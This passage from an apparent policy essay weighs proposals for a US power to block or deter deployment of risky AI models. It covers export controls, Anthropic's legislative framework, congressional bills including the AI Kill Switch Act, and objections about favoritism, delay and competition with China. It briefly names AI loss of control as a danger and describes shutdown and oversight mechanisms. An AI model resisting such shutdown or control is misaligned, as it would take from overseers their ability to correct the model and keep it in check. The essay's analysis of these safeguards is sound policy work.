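A finding might concern a virus instead of a missile, one that the model would let a patient novice make. If the model had 100 million users, 40 million of them Americans in the United States, and one user in every ten million were willing to try, there would be ten dangerous users. A perfectly enforced export control would cut off six of them and leave four with full access, which is far from good enough for a pathogen that could spread widely.

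The next order might not affect Americans at all. HSF Kramer reports that after the June order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. This could let it comply with a future order by cutting off only foreigners. Export law would then target foreign users more precisely, but it would be less useful against a danger that could come from any user, including Americans.

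Cyber capability is an intermediate case between missiles and viruses. Fable 5 might help both a foreign intelligence service and a criminal in Florida. A finding of cyber uplift needs to specify which user it concerns, because that determines whether export law is a sensible response.

### Proposals for a power to block deployment

Two days before the Commerce Department's letter, Amodei called for the federal government to have the power "to block or deter deployment" of a model that poses unacceptable risks. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground unsafe airplanes. The power would cover only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A qualified third party would test the largest models for these dangers.

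Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a legislative framework. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. For a model that could help people make viruses, the process would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer tests the model and publishes a summary of the results.
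2. An independent evaluator reviews the developer's risk report and publishes its own assessment.
3. A government agency checks whether the developer skipped a required step, whether the evaluator was independent and had enough access, and whether either assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.
4. If it finds a violation, the agency seeks a fine or a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects it. In extreme cases, it can seek limits on a model already in use.

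The agency could not act on its own opinion of the risk. Under one of the framework's options, it would also have to sue and let a court impose the remedy, and the court could use a fast or provisional procedure for imminent dangers. Other options would let the agency act directly, subject to quick court review. All of these look more like a power to intervene when an assessment goes badly than a license, because a developer would not need permission before each release.

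OpenAI's proposal is weaker on this point. Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI's evaluator could not block deployment. Several members of Congress want stronger powers:

- The Frontier Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
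- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep the ability to shut down their most advanced systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.
- A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would require federal approval before the release of any advanced model, which is a true deployment license. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) adds that it would ban models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons, and gives it little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

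In September, senators were also negotiating a compromise that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). They were considering giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a model, and barring states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. President Trump suggested that existing powers were enough, which made a bill unlikely to become law even if Congress passed it.

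Anthropic's framework would do little about the seeker. Conventional arms are not among its four dangers, and CAISI's finding would count only if an assessment under the law also found a catastrophic risk in one of those four. This limit is defensible, since a slight improvement to a foreign army's missile is not the kind of catastrophe these proposals address. But export law would still have to deal with most findings about conventional weapons, even if Congress passed Anthropic's plan in full.

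### Favoritism, delay and competitiveness

The most serious objection to a blocking power is that officials might use it to reward friends and punish enemies. The James Madison Institute, another think tank, fears that the government could block a model until its developer made political concessions, such as explaining why the model disagreed with federal policy. The institute would rather rely on CAISI's voluntary tests. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the current process "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS reprinted.

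These criticisms count at least as much against the present arrangement as against a new statute. In June 2026 the government had no general power to block models, but it blocked two using a law with weaker safeguards than Anthropic proposes. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government is going to block and unblock models, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic's framework is meant to do this by requiring the agency to hold models of equivalent capability to the same standard. Under that rule, a developer could have asked a court why Fable 5 needed restricting when GPT-5.5 did not.

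Delay is harder to avoid. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and complains in the same essay that new drugs take seven to eight years to get through review. The Institute for Security and Technology finds that most of what OpenAI's plan depends on doesn't exist yet, including the bodies that would assess models. Khan said the administration had not hired the experts it needed.

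Critics also worry that review would help China. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, warns that limits on releases and exports could slow American developers and help Chinese rivals win in foreign markets. The White House took a similar argument seriously before the June 2 order. According to R Street Institute, it cut a planned 90-day review window to 30 days after industry leaders objected.

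The difference between a 30-day and a 90-day wait matters when the lead is short. If the best American models are four months ahead of open-weight Chinese ones, making every American release wait 90 days cuts the lead in released models to about one month, while a 30-day wait cuts it to about three. These figures overstate the loss if reviewers can start while the developer is still running its own tests. They also assume that Chinese releases stay on schedule, but delaying American releases would also delay distillation, since nobody can copy a model's answers before it is available.

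Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds weaken that charge because they spare small companies and put the burden on Anthropic and its largest rivals. They would also exempt a small company with a very capable weapons model, though BIS could still send that company a letter.
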